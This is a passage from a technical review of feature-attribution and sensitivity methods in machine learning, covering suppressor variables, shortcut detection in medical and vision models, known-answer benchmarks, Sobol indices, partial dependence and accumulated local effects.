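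For larger changes, a user can run the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. If the output differs from a constant by ε at any point, it must differ from that constant over a stretch of length at least ε/L. Each randomly chosen input has some minimum chance of falling in that stretch, so the chance that all n inputs miss it shrinks exponentially with n. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten pixels and L = 1, in which a user tests whether changes of 5% in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

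Switching to another method built on the same axioms is unlikely to help, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) finds that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

When features are correlated, retraining a model can also change their attribution ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of such features can at once be faithful to every model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair in order. In the error-free barometer example, equally good models can give the pressure an interventional score of 2 − w and the needle a score of w, for any w. A faithful ranking puts the pressure first if w is below 1 and the needle first if w is above 1, so the order can reverse when retraining changes w.

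Caraker and colleagues found unstable attribution rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from what the model in use depends on.

### Suppressor variables

Scores can also mislead when they describe the model accurately. Let the outcome be y = z, where z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let d be a normally distributed disturbance with an average of 0, independent of z. The model has two features:

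x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

For example, x₁ could be the reading of an instrument that drifts with its own temperature, and x₂ the reading of a thermometer inside its case. On its own, x₂ is useless for predicting y. But x₁ − x₂ = z, so the model Ŷ = x₁ − x₂ is always right, and no model that uses only x₁ can be. A feature such as x₂, which is unrelated to the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature, is called a suppressor variable.

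In a record with z = −1 and d = 3, x₁ is 2, x₂ is 3 and the prediction is −1. Integrated Gradients (with a baseline of 0) and interventional Shapley values both give x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of −3. The score for x₂ is therefore larger in absolute value, even though x₂ is unrelated to the outcome.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the scores for a more general version in which the features share only part of their noise. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of Shapley values all give the suppressor a non-zero score. So does permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values between records and measures how much the error grows. The methods that give it exactly 0 use the correlations in the data. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the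 model's output. In the example above, the output is z, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of the marker used to diagnose it differs between them. A good model corrects for this difference, so sex gets a substantial score. A doctor might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. Another doctor, who knows that it doesn't, might reject the model as untrustworthy. Yet Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed this kind of check when they introduced LIME, using the example of a doctor who decides whether to trust a flu diagnosis by looking at the symptoms LIME highlights.

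Removing a suppressor can worsen the problem that worried the expert. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute, such as sex, in order to remove its influence from other features. Similarly, the model x₁ − x₂ uses x₂ to remove the influence of d from x₁, so its output does not vary with d. If an auditor has x₂ removed, the new model has to rely on x₁, and its output will vary with d.

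To measure how well methods avoid suppressors, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. Some pixels carried a signal that differed between two classes, and some carried a disturbance unrelated to the class. The researchers trained linear classifiers and rated how well each method's scores separated the signal pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, even when the classifiers were nearly perfect. Pattern came close to 1, but the benchmark favours it because Pattern measures covariance and the benchmark defines the right answer by association with the class. The data were also artificial, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that how much suppressors matter in practice is hard to estimate.

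### Is the suppressor's score wrong?

The score correctly describes the function x₁ − x₂. Deleting x₂ would make the predictions worse, which a developer who wants to drop unused features needs to know. If the thermometer broke and always read 0, the prediction would be wrong by d. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which features influence the output can be useful, for example in debugging.

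They object that studying a model without its training data isn't enough, because x₁ and x₂ do not vary independently. Since x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d, a rise of 1 in d raises both inputs by 1, and the output x₁ − x₂ stays at z. Raising only x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1, but the resulting pair of inputs never occurs while both instruments work. In real records x₁ and x₂ always differ by exactly 1, and after this change they would differ by 0 or 2.

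Both sides are right, but about different changes. The score for x₂ is good evidence that the model depends on x₂, but it is not evidence that x₂ is related to the outcome, let alone that x₂ causes it. Ma and Tourani (2020) likewise conclude in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* that a feature's Shapley value does not reflect its causal relationship with the target.

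A high score on an unexpected feature is therefore a reason to investigate the model, but not to reject it. The feature could be a harmful shortcut or a useful suppressor, and the scores may look much the same in both cases. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) found this for watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs.

### Attempts to remove false positives

In 2025, researchers extended Pattern to non-linear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduced PatternLocal, which starts from a linear imitation of the model near one input, such as the one LIME produces. It applies the imitation to the training records, giving more weight to those near the input, and scores each feature by

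aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ)/(Var(ỹ) + λ),

where ỹ is the output of the imitation and λ is a constant that stabilises the estimate. For x₁ − x₂ and a wide neighbourhood, ỹ equals z and x₂ gets a score of 0.

The scores depend heavily on the width of the neighbourhood. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the weighted records spread out about equally in every direction, whatever the correlations in the full data. The scores then become proportional to the weights of the linear imitation, so the suppressor is credited again. In a very wide neighbourhood, the linear imitation may no longer resemble the model.

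Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on images of simple shapes in noise, where it mostly did much better than other attribution methods. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, it did no better than simple edge-detection filters, which don't use the model. The filters failed on example brain scans with artificial lesions, while PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME.

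The researchers tuned every method by comparing its scores with the known right answers. This makes the comparison fair, but a user with real data has no such answers to tune with. PatternLocal also needs enough training records near each input and images that line up with one another.

Martin and Haufe (2026) argue in *cc-Shapley* that PatternLocal and PatternGAM, a related method for additive models, essentially relate one feature at a time to the target and can therefore miss interactions. Suppose the target y is 1 if exactly one of two coins lands heads. Neither coin alone helps predict y, but together they determine it. The objection is weaker for PatternLocal, because an interaction can look linear near a single input.

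Their alternative keeps the Shapley average over sets of features S, but measures the contribution of feature j as

E[Y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

In one example, a model predicts diabetes from a patient's blood glucose and the carbohydrates in their breakfast. Diabetes and breakfast both raise glucose. Among patients with the same glucose level, those who ate more carbohydrates are less likely to have diabetes, because breakfast explains part of the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast appear to protect against diabetes. If the calculation sets glucose by intervention instead, the glucose level no longer carries information about what caused it, and breakfast gets a score of 0.

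This solves the suppressor problem for anyone who knows the causal graph. However, the formula contains the outcome Y and not the model f, so it gives the same scores for every model and cannot show what a particular model depends on. It also does not separate causes from other correlates. With the original barometer and C = P = 1, the needle still gets a score of 0.5, because its reading carries information about the wind.

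### Standards for a correct explanation

Haufe and colleagues trace these disputes to a lack of agreement about what problems attribution methods should solve. Researchers usually design an algorithm first and then look for uses, so there is no definition of a correct answer. A common test of an explanation is to delete the highest-scoring features and check whether the predictions get worse. Deleting the suppressor x₂ makes them worse, so a method that ranks it first passes. Expert judgement isn't a sufficient test either, because an expert may reject a correct explanation that involves an unfamiliar pattern.

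One proposal is that researchers start from what users need to know. A regulator may ask whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions, a doctor may ask whether a model relies on confounded features, and a developer may ask which features the model uses at all. Researchers would turn each question into a formal problem and design a method to solve it. They would then analyse the method mathematically, test it on data with known answers, and only afterwards improve qualities such as robustness.

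Haufe and colleagues have formalised a requirement called the statistical association property, under which a feature may get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. Bilodeau and colleagues instead judge a method by how often it leads the user to the right one of two competing hypotheses about the model. Their standard concerns the model's behaviour, while the association property concerns the data, so a method can meet one and fail the other.

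The association property rules out credit for suppressors, but it is a poor test of causation. The barometer needle is associated with the wind, so a method can give it a high score without violating the property. Each coin in the example above is a cause of y, yet the property requires a score of 0 for both. If people will act on an explanation, the standard for judging it would have to specify an intervention and which response counts as correct.

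## How often have attribution methods caught a model relying on the wrong thing?

Attribution methods have helped researchers find shortcuts in models that read chest X-rays and inspect factory products. In the most convincing cases, the researchers then altered the suspect feature and measured how the model responded. Nobody knows what share of shortcuts these methods catch, because a shortcut that everyone misses goes unreported. Experiments with planted shortcuts suggest that attribution maps can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, but are much less reliable at finding an unsuspected one.

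### Asthma and pneumonia

The most famous case involved a readable model rather than an attribution method. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) A less accurate model consisted of rules that people could read, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying.

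The researchers took the rule to the project's doctors, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule therefore made good predictions for patients who received the usual care. Using it to decide who could go home would have been dangerous, because patients with asthma could have missed the care that lowered their risk.

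The project's researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and they knew ways to correct that, but they could not tell what else might need correcting. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to the records of 14,199 patients. The model adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. It was more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.843, but it again scored asthma as protective. It also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. The researchers suspected that early or aggressive treatment explained these two patterns too, but had not yet investigated them.

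The case is good evidence for readable models, but it provides little evidence about attribution, since nobody found the asthma pattern by explaining the neural network. Confirmation came from doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma, because an experiment that withheld care would have been unethical.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The groups had typically taken the positive images from one source and the negative images from another, so a network could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way, with 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. The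 networks did well on held-out images from these sources, but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

This drop suggested a shortcut but did not identify it. DeGrave and colleagues then computed attribution maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image, and the patient's shoulders.

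To test the letters' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, an increase in the odds of about a millionfold. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the output for the positive image as much as the letters did, and only four raised the output for the negative image more. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners raised the log-odds by 6.57, and only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

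These edits show that the model responds strongly to the letters and the shoulders in the edited images, but not how much of its overall accuracy depends on them. DeGrave and colleagues conclude from the whole investigation that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease. They also warn that testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. For example, networks could recognise whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front, even in images from new hospitals. A COVID-19 model could exploit this wherever sicker patients tend to have one type of image.

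Later studies have not always tested whether models relied on the features their attribution maps highlighted. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the maps highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations as well as the lungs. The study describes the wires, tubes and annotations only as possible shortcuts. Without an edit like the marker swap, we can't tell whether the models relied on them.

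### The Clever Hans studies

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared attribution maps with pixel-by-pixel annotations of real anomalies, and found that every anomaly detector it studied at least occasionally gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Researchers named this effect after Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language.

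In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for reliance on the wrong features in networks that learn general-purpose descriptions of images without task-specific labels. Developers build many other models on top of these networks, so a single flaw can spread widely. The researchers used extensions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP works backwards from a network's output, dividing each neuron's share of that output among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. One extension explains why a network treats two images as similar.

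CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. A classifier of truck types trained on CLIP's representations of the images was 85.0% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 80.5% when researchers added the logo to every image. A network trained with labels was generally more stable under such changes, which makes it less likely that accuracy fell because the logo covered something important.

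A second test examined a detector that finds manufacturing defects by comparing each photograph with photographs of flawless products. The explanations showed that part of its anomaly score came from fine-grained detail in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues then shrank the photographs with better software, which smooths out such detail. The share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the image quality had improved. This confirmation is particularly useful because a factory could easily make the same change without expecting harm.

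### Shortcuts that nobody found

Estimating a detection rate requires knowing how many shortcuts the methods caught and how many they missed, but published successes give only the first number. Ten published catches would mean a detection rate of 91% if the methods had missed one other shortcut, but 1% if they had missed 990. Caruana (2017) raised this problem in a talk about the pneumonia project, asking what other bad patterns the readable rules had failed to reveal.

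The published cases also offered unusually good conditions for detecting shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues chose a task where the data sources made shortcuts very likely, and the poor results in Spain gave them another reason to look. Letters and logos are easy to recognise once a map highlights them. A slight difference in contrast between two scanners would be much harder to recognise, because it affects the whole image, including the parts a doctor would expect the model to use.

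### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can count how often attribution methods miss a shortcut if they plant the shortcuts themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) for models that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They called a model faulty if adding the shortcut to other images switched its predictions to that class for more than 85% of them, and normal if none of the shortcuts did so for more than 10%.

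They then compared each method's map with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. The similarity score is 1 for identical maps, and they treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. For images with the hospital tag, the average scores were:

| Method | Bone age, faulty model | Bone age, normal model | Dog breeds, faulty model | Dog breeds, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
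| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The faulty models' maps highlighted the tag, but so did the normal models' maps, and for dog breeds the difference was small or even reversed. Some of the highlighting in the normal models' maps could be accurate, since a normal model may still react slightly to the tag. But a user would struggle to tell such a map from that of a model whose predictions the tag controls. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it, even to someone who knew what to look for.

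An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may examine only images that lack it, and no attribution map of those images can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise auditors to use attribution to confirm a specific suspicion, by applying it to images that contain the suspected shortcut.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People who saw only a faulty model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and with each of two other kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. Among the groups that were warned, only the one using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV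 measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

More recent experiments vary how often the shortcut appears in training and check whether the attributions change with it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in a small set of pictures of dogs, ships and cars. As the patch became more common in training, the model mistook more ships with the patch for dogs, and a growing share of the most highlighted pixels fell inside the patch. The method caught the shortcut, but the test used images known to contain it.

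*Hide and Seek* (2026) found a clear failure in one attribution method, which approximates a classifier with a weighted sum of human-readable concepts. The paper trained classifiers with a shortcut in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of ten percentage points. As a classifier relies more on the shortcut, its accuracy on images without the shortcut falls, and a sound method should give less credit to the real content of the image. On photographs of celebrities, the correlation between the credit this method gave to real content and accuracy without the shortcut was −0.84. The credit was highest when the shortcut was in every training image and the classifier had largely stopped working without it.

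Other recent work tries to make the search more systematic. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticises most earlier studies for examining maps one image at a time, without statistical tests across the dataset. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution and tests whether the rankings differ between models. However, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that pooling maps can be a problem because it assumes that the shortcut contributes in the same place in every image.

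*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, starts with a list of suspicious cues and looks for training texts that contain a cue but whose correct label is not the one that usually goes with it. If the model predicts the usual label for these texts more often than it does when the cue is absent, the method then tests altered versions of the texts. This checks the model's behaviour directly but misses any shortcut that is not on the list.

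### Benchmarks with known answers

A planted shortcut tells us where one part of an attribution map should be bright. Some researchers have gone further and built problems where they know the correct score for every feature. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 458 grid points and with the same correlations between places as in real observations. They then computed an outcome, which stands for the climate of some region, as

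F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈),

where xᵢ is the departure from normal temperature at point i. Each Cᵢ is a random function made of straight pieces, with Cᵢ(0) = 0. Because the outcome is a sum with no interactions, the correct score for point i, relative to a baseline of normal temperatures everywhere, is Cᵢ(xᵢ).

In one test, a neural network explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the outcome, and its attribution maps were compared with the correct scores on 100,000 new examples. The average correlation was about 0.8 for Integrated Gradients, for a standard form of LRP, for multiplying each input by its gradient, and for setting one input at a time to zero. It was almost 0 for plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which measure only the slope. The slope can have the opposite sign to a point's contribution when the point is colder than normal.

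Some of these methods describe the network better than a correlation of 0.8 suggests. If the network were identical to F, Integrated Gradients would return exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ), and so would setting one input to zero. Most of their shortfall must therefore come from differences between the network and F. An accurate network can still differ from F, probably because neighbouring points have similar temperatures and the network can shift weight between them with little effect on its predictions. However, the benchmark does not test the hardest problem in attribution, which is how to divide credit between features that interact, as in min(x₁, x₂).

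Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) built a second benchmark, for networks that process images, in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. Each image contains circular and square frames, and the network must decide which shape covers more pixels. Relative to a blank image, every pixel in a circle should count towards the answer "circles" and every pixel in a square should count against it. The network was right more than 99% of the time, but the methods gave very different explanations of the same predictions. In the paper's examples, a form of LRP that keeps only positive contributions had correlations of 0.1–0.2 with the correct attributions, while a form that combines two rules reached 0.8–0.9. Integrated Gradients and an approximation of Shapley values scored 0.5–0.6.

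These figures depend on the assumption that the network solves the task by counting the pixels in each shape. A network that estimated size from the outlines could be nearly as accurate, but an attribution map that correctly showed this would score poorly.

The researchers also subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its predictions did not change. This is like switching a temperature record from kelvin to degrees Celsius. Several methods, including Integrated Gradients and most forms of LRP, then gave no credit to the interior of the frames, whose pixels now had the value 0. With Integrated Gradients, the user can prevent this by moving the baseline to −1 as well, but multiplying the input by the gradient has no adjustable baseline.

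### When methods disagree about the same model

Most real problems have no correct map to compare with. Mamalakis and colleagues also trained a network to count atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) in simulated weather. The methods again produced very different maps, and several were too noisy to interpret. A scientist who used only one method would not have seen this disagreement.

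Some disagreements arise because the methods use different baselines. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found that in simple cases the scores from different methods are often proportional, and the baseline changes their average and scale. The effect can be more serious in complex models. Sarpong and Commey cite a case where changing the baseline from zero to the average input reversed the signs Integrated Gradients gave to most features.

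Other disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* with the Lorenz-63 system, three chaotic equations for a simplified form of convection. They trained a network to forecast the system a short time ahead, and it explained 99.99% of the variance. They then used the equations to calculate the true derivatives of the future state with respect to the present one. Putting these derivatives into the formulas for the plain gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients gave them a separate correct answer for each type of method.

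With one exception, the sizes of a method's scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the correct answer for its own type of method, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with the correct answers for other types. A gradient map and an Integrated Gradients map can therefore look quite different even when both are right.

The network's attribution scores matched the physics least well in the stable regions of the system, where its forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues explain that small errors don't grow quickly there, so a network can forecast accurately even if it responds wrongly to changes in its inputs. The plain gradient is the exact slope of the network's output, so any difference from the true derivative is an error in the network, not in the attribution method.

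## What does changing a model's inputs show that attribution does not?

A feature can have a positive attribution score even though raising it would lower the output. Sensitivity tests measure that response by changing an input and recording how the output changes. The function f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, illustrates the main methods.

### From one input to many

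In this example the gradient, or slope, ∂f/∂x₁ is 1 + x₂, which is −0.5 when x₂ = −1.5 and 2 when x₂ = 1. A finite perturbation changes x₁ by a chosen amount δ and computes f(x₁ + δ, x₂) − f(x₁, x₂). Here the result is δ(1 + x₂), which equals δ times the gradient because f is a straight line in x₁ when x₂ is fixed. If a model's output is curved in x₁, the result can differ from δ times the gradient. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere, even where a modest step would cross a jump. A hydrologist who wants to know how a river model responds to 10% more rain should therefore test a change of 10%.

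To see more than one step, an analyst can vary x over its whole range for record i, keep that record's other features at their values rᵢ, and plot f(x, rᵢ). This gives an individual curve for each record. The partial dependence curve is their average over all n records:

PD(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, rᵢ).

In the example, each individual curve for x₁ is a line with slope 1 + x₂. Since x₂ averages 0, the partial dependence curve is a line with slope 1. But about 16% of records have x₂ below −1, so their curves slope downwards.

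A feature's partial dependence curve can be flat even when the output depends on that feature. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, consider the product x₁x₂ of two features that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. The output depends entirely on the two features, but half the individual curves rise and half fall, so their average is flat.

### Sobol indices

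Sobol indices detect such cases by measuring how much of the output's variance comes from each feature. For independent features, the first-order index of x₁ is the share of the variance that x₁ explains on its own, and the total index is the share that remains, on average, when all the other features R are known:

S₁ = Var(E[f | X₁])/Var(f)

T₁ = E[Var(f | R)]/Var(f)

For f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the three terms are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so Var(f) = 3. Given x₁ alone, the expected output is x₁, which has variance 1, so the first-order index of x₁ is 1/3. With x₂ fixed, the output still varies with x₁ as (1 + x₂)x₁, which has variance (1 + x₂)². This averages 2 over x₂, so the total index of x₁ is 2/3. The difference of 1/3 comes from the interaction x₁x₂. The interaction counts towards the total index of both features, so those indices add up to more than 1.

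An analyst can estimate the total index without knowing the formula for f. The analyst draws two independent records, replaces x₁ in the first with its value from the second, and records the squared change in the output. T₁ is half the average squared change, divided by the variance of the output.

Gao and Zhao show that Shapley values computed from these variances split each interaction equally. For the product of random signs, both features would get 1/2, which doesn't reveal whether they act separately or together. Each feature's first-order index is 0 and its total index is 1, which shows that they act only together. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the total index is 0 only if the model does not depend on the feature, provided the index is computed by drawing that feature independently of the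 others. Attribution scores of the kind that Bilodeau and colleagues studied offer no such guarantee. The guarantee for the total index covers only the range of inputs in the calculation, and an estimate from a limited number of runs can still miss a rare effect.

### Inputs the model never met

Changing one feature while holding correlated ones fixed can create records that could not exist, as can computing interventional Shapley values. The model's output on those records depends on how the fitting method happens to extrapolate.

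In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) tested permutation importance, the rise in a model's error after shuffling one feature's values. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. They trained three kinds of model on 2,000 records and ranked the features by permutation importance. A linear model gave the right order. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a neural network both ranked the correlated pair above the other three features with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Shuffling one of the pair moved records into regions without training data, where a forest bases its predictions on distant records.

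Partial dependence has the same problem, even in accurate models. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, simulated 200 records in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂² plus noise. Neural networks predicted the outcome about as well as the noise allowed, but over 50 repetitions, many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

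Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), moves each record only a short distance. It divides the range of the feature into intervals with edges z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. For each record in interval k, it computes the model's output with the feature at the upper edge and at the lower edge, and takes the difference. It then averages the differences within each interval, adds up the averages from left to right, and shifts the curve so that its mean is 0:

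ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)] − constant.

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to x, and the inner sum over the nₖ records in interval k. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a rule-based prediction method, uses 20 intervals whose edges are quantiles of the data. ALE requires two model runs per record, while partial dependence requires one per record for every point on the curve. In Apley's simulation, the ALE curves were close to the true effects in every repetition.

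Averaging the output over records with similar values of x₁ also avoids strange inputs, but the resulting marginal curve mixes in the effects of features correlated with x₁. The table shows all three curves for f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, first with independent features and then with a correlation of 0.8.

| Curve for x₁ | Independent features | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | x₁ | x₁ |
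| Marginal | x₁ | 1.8x₁ + 0.8x₁² |
| ALE | x₁ | x₁ + 0.4x₁² − 0.4 |

The marginal curve includes part of the separate effect of x₂, so its first coefficient is 1.8. The ALE curve avoids that error, but it bends upwards because records with a high x₁ tend to have a high x₂, and the output responds more strongly to x₁ when x₂ is high. Partial dependence averages the response over all values of x₂. Apley considers it unclear whether ALE or partial dependence is more meaningful when features are correlated and interact strongly, and recommends looking at the interaction itself.

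ALE also can't supply information that the data lack. If a barometer measures pressure without error, moving its needle even slightly while holding pressure constant produces a record unlike any in the training data.

Borgonovo and colleagues still shuffle each feature, but they first rescale it to follow a normal distribution, predict it from the other features, and shuffle only the part left unpredicted. In a regression model of Boston house prices, freely shuffling a zoning variable raised the mean squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. With the restricted method, the error rose by 0.72. Shapley values for this model were also distorted. For one house with a predicted price of $6,000, the tax rate had a Shapley value of +$448,000, and the calculation used an altered record with a predicted price of about minus $1 million. A random forest fitted to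 the same data was much less affected.

Restricted shuffling measures how much information a feature adds to the others, so it can assign low importance to a feature on which the model depends heavily. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, raising the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.9 lowers the true restricted importance of each from 0.17 to 0.03, although each feature's weight in the formula stays at 1. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that restricted and unrestricted measures often differ drastically when features are highly correlated. An analyst who changes one input by itself should report how far the altered records lie from the data.

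### When partial dependence shows a causal effect

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that partial dependence has the same formula as a standard method for removing confounding from observational data, called back-door adjustment:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σᵣ E[Y | X = x, R = r] P(R = r).

Partial dependence replaces the conditional average on the right with the model's output f(x, r). It therefore estimates the effect of X on Y only if the model closely approximates that average, which a good overall score does not guarantee.

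The other features R must also block every back-door path, which is any chain of arrows between X and Y, whatever their directions, that begins with an arrow into X. R must not include any effect of X, because holding an effect fixed removes the part of X's influence that passes through it. The data must also contain the combinations of x and r that the formula uses, so unrealistic inputs are a problem here too.

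Adding features doesn't always bring a curve closer to the causal effect. Including a common cause blocks the path that runs through it, but including a common effect can open a path. Suppose the graph contains both X ← M → Y and X ← A → M ← B → Y. Including M blocks the first path but opens the second, because A and B become correlated among records with the same M. Including A or B as well blocks the second path.

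Zhao and Hastie applied these conditions to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that air pollution affects none of the other features and that those features block every back-door path. The curves from three kinds of model were roughly flat until pollution reached a high level, where the predicted price dropped. Zhao and Hastie left open whether the drop was causal or came from confounding that the features did not capture.

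The assumptions clearly fail for distance from the city's employment centres, because distance may affect other features, such as crime. In the raw data, more distant houses cost more. The individual curves sloped the other way, so the model predicted higher prices closer to the centres among areas with the same crime rate and other features. These curves can show at most the direct effect of distance, not the total effect of moving jobs further from a neighbourhood.

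Different models can also give different estimates of the effect. On data for 398 cars, three methods showed that acceleration had little effect on fuel economy, but their curves differed in shape and in the direction of the effect. Zhao and Hastie recommend using partial dependence to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing them with an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, test only whether a feature is a direct cause of the outcome. They switch an on-off feature in every record and average the change in the model's output. They prove that a non-zero average means the feature is a direct cause if the model gives the exact conditional probabilities, every relevant variable is in the data, and no feature is an effect of the outcome. Their proof also assumes faithfulness,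 which means that every independence in the data reflects the causal graph rather than effects that happen to cancel.

They also state the converse, that an average of zero rules out a direct cause. This is less safe, because a cause's effects can average to zero if it raises the output in some records and lowers it in others.

The requirement to measure every relevant variable is hard to meet. Cheng and colleagues give the example of ice cream sales, which predict drownings without causing them. When a cause is missing from the data, they accept a proxy for it. A proxy may be enough to judge whether a model's reasoning is plausible, but not to predict what would happen if someone changed the proxy.

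### Causal dependence plots

Partial dependence holds the other features fixed even when the change under study would alter them. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, let the change spread instead. The user supplies a causal graph of the features, with an equation for each. For every record, the method sets the chosen feature to x, uses the equations to work out how the record's other features would respond, and runs the model on the result. The average is

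TD(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, Rᵢ(x)),

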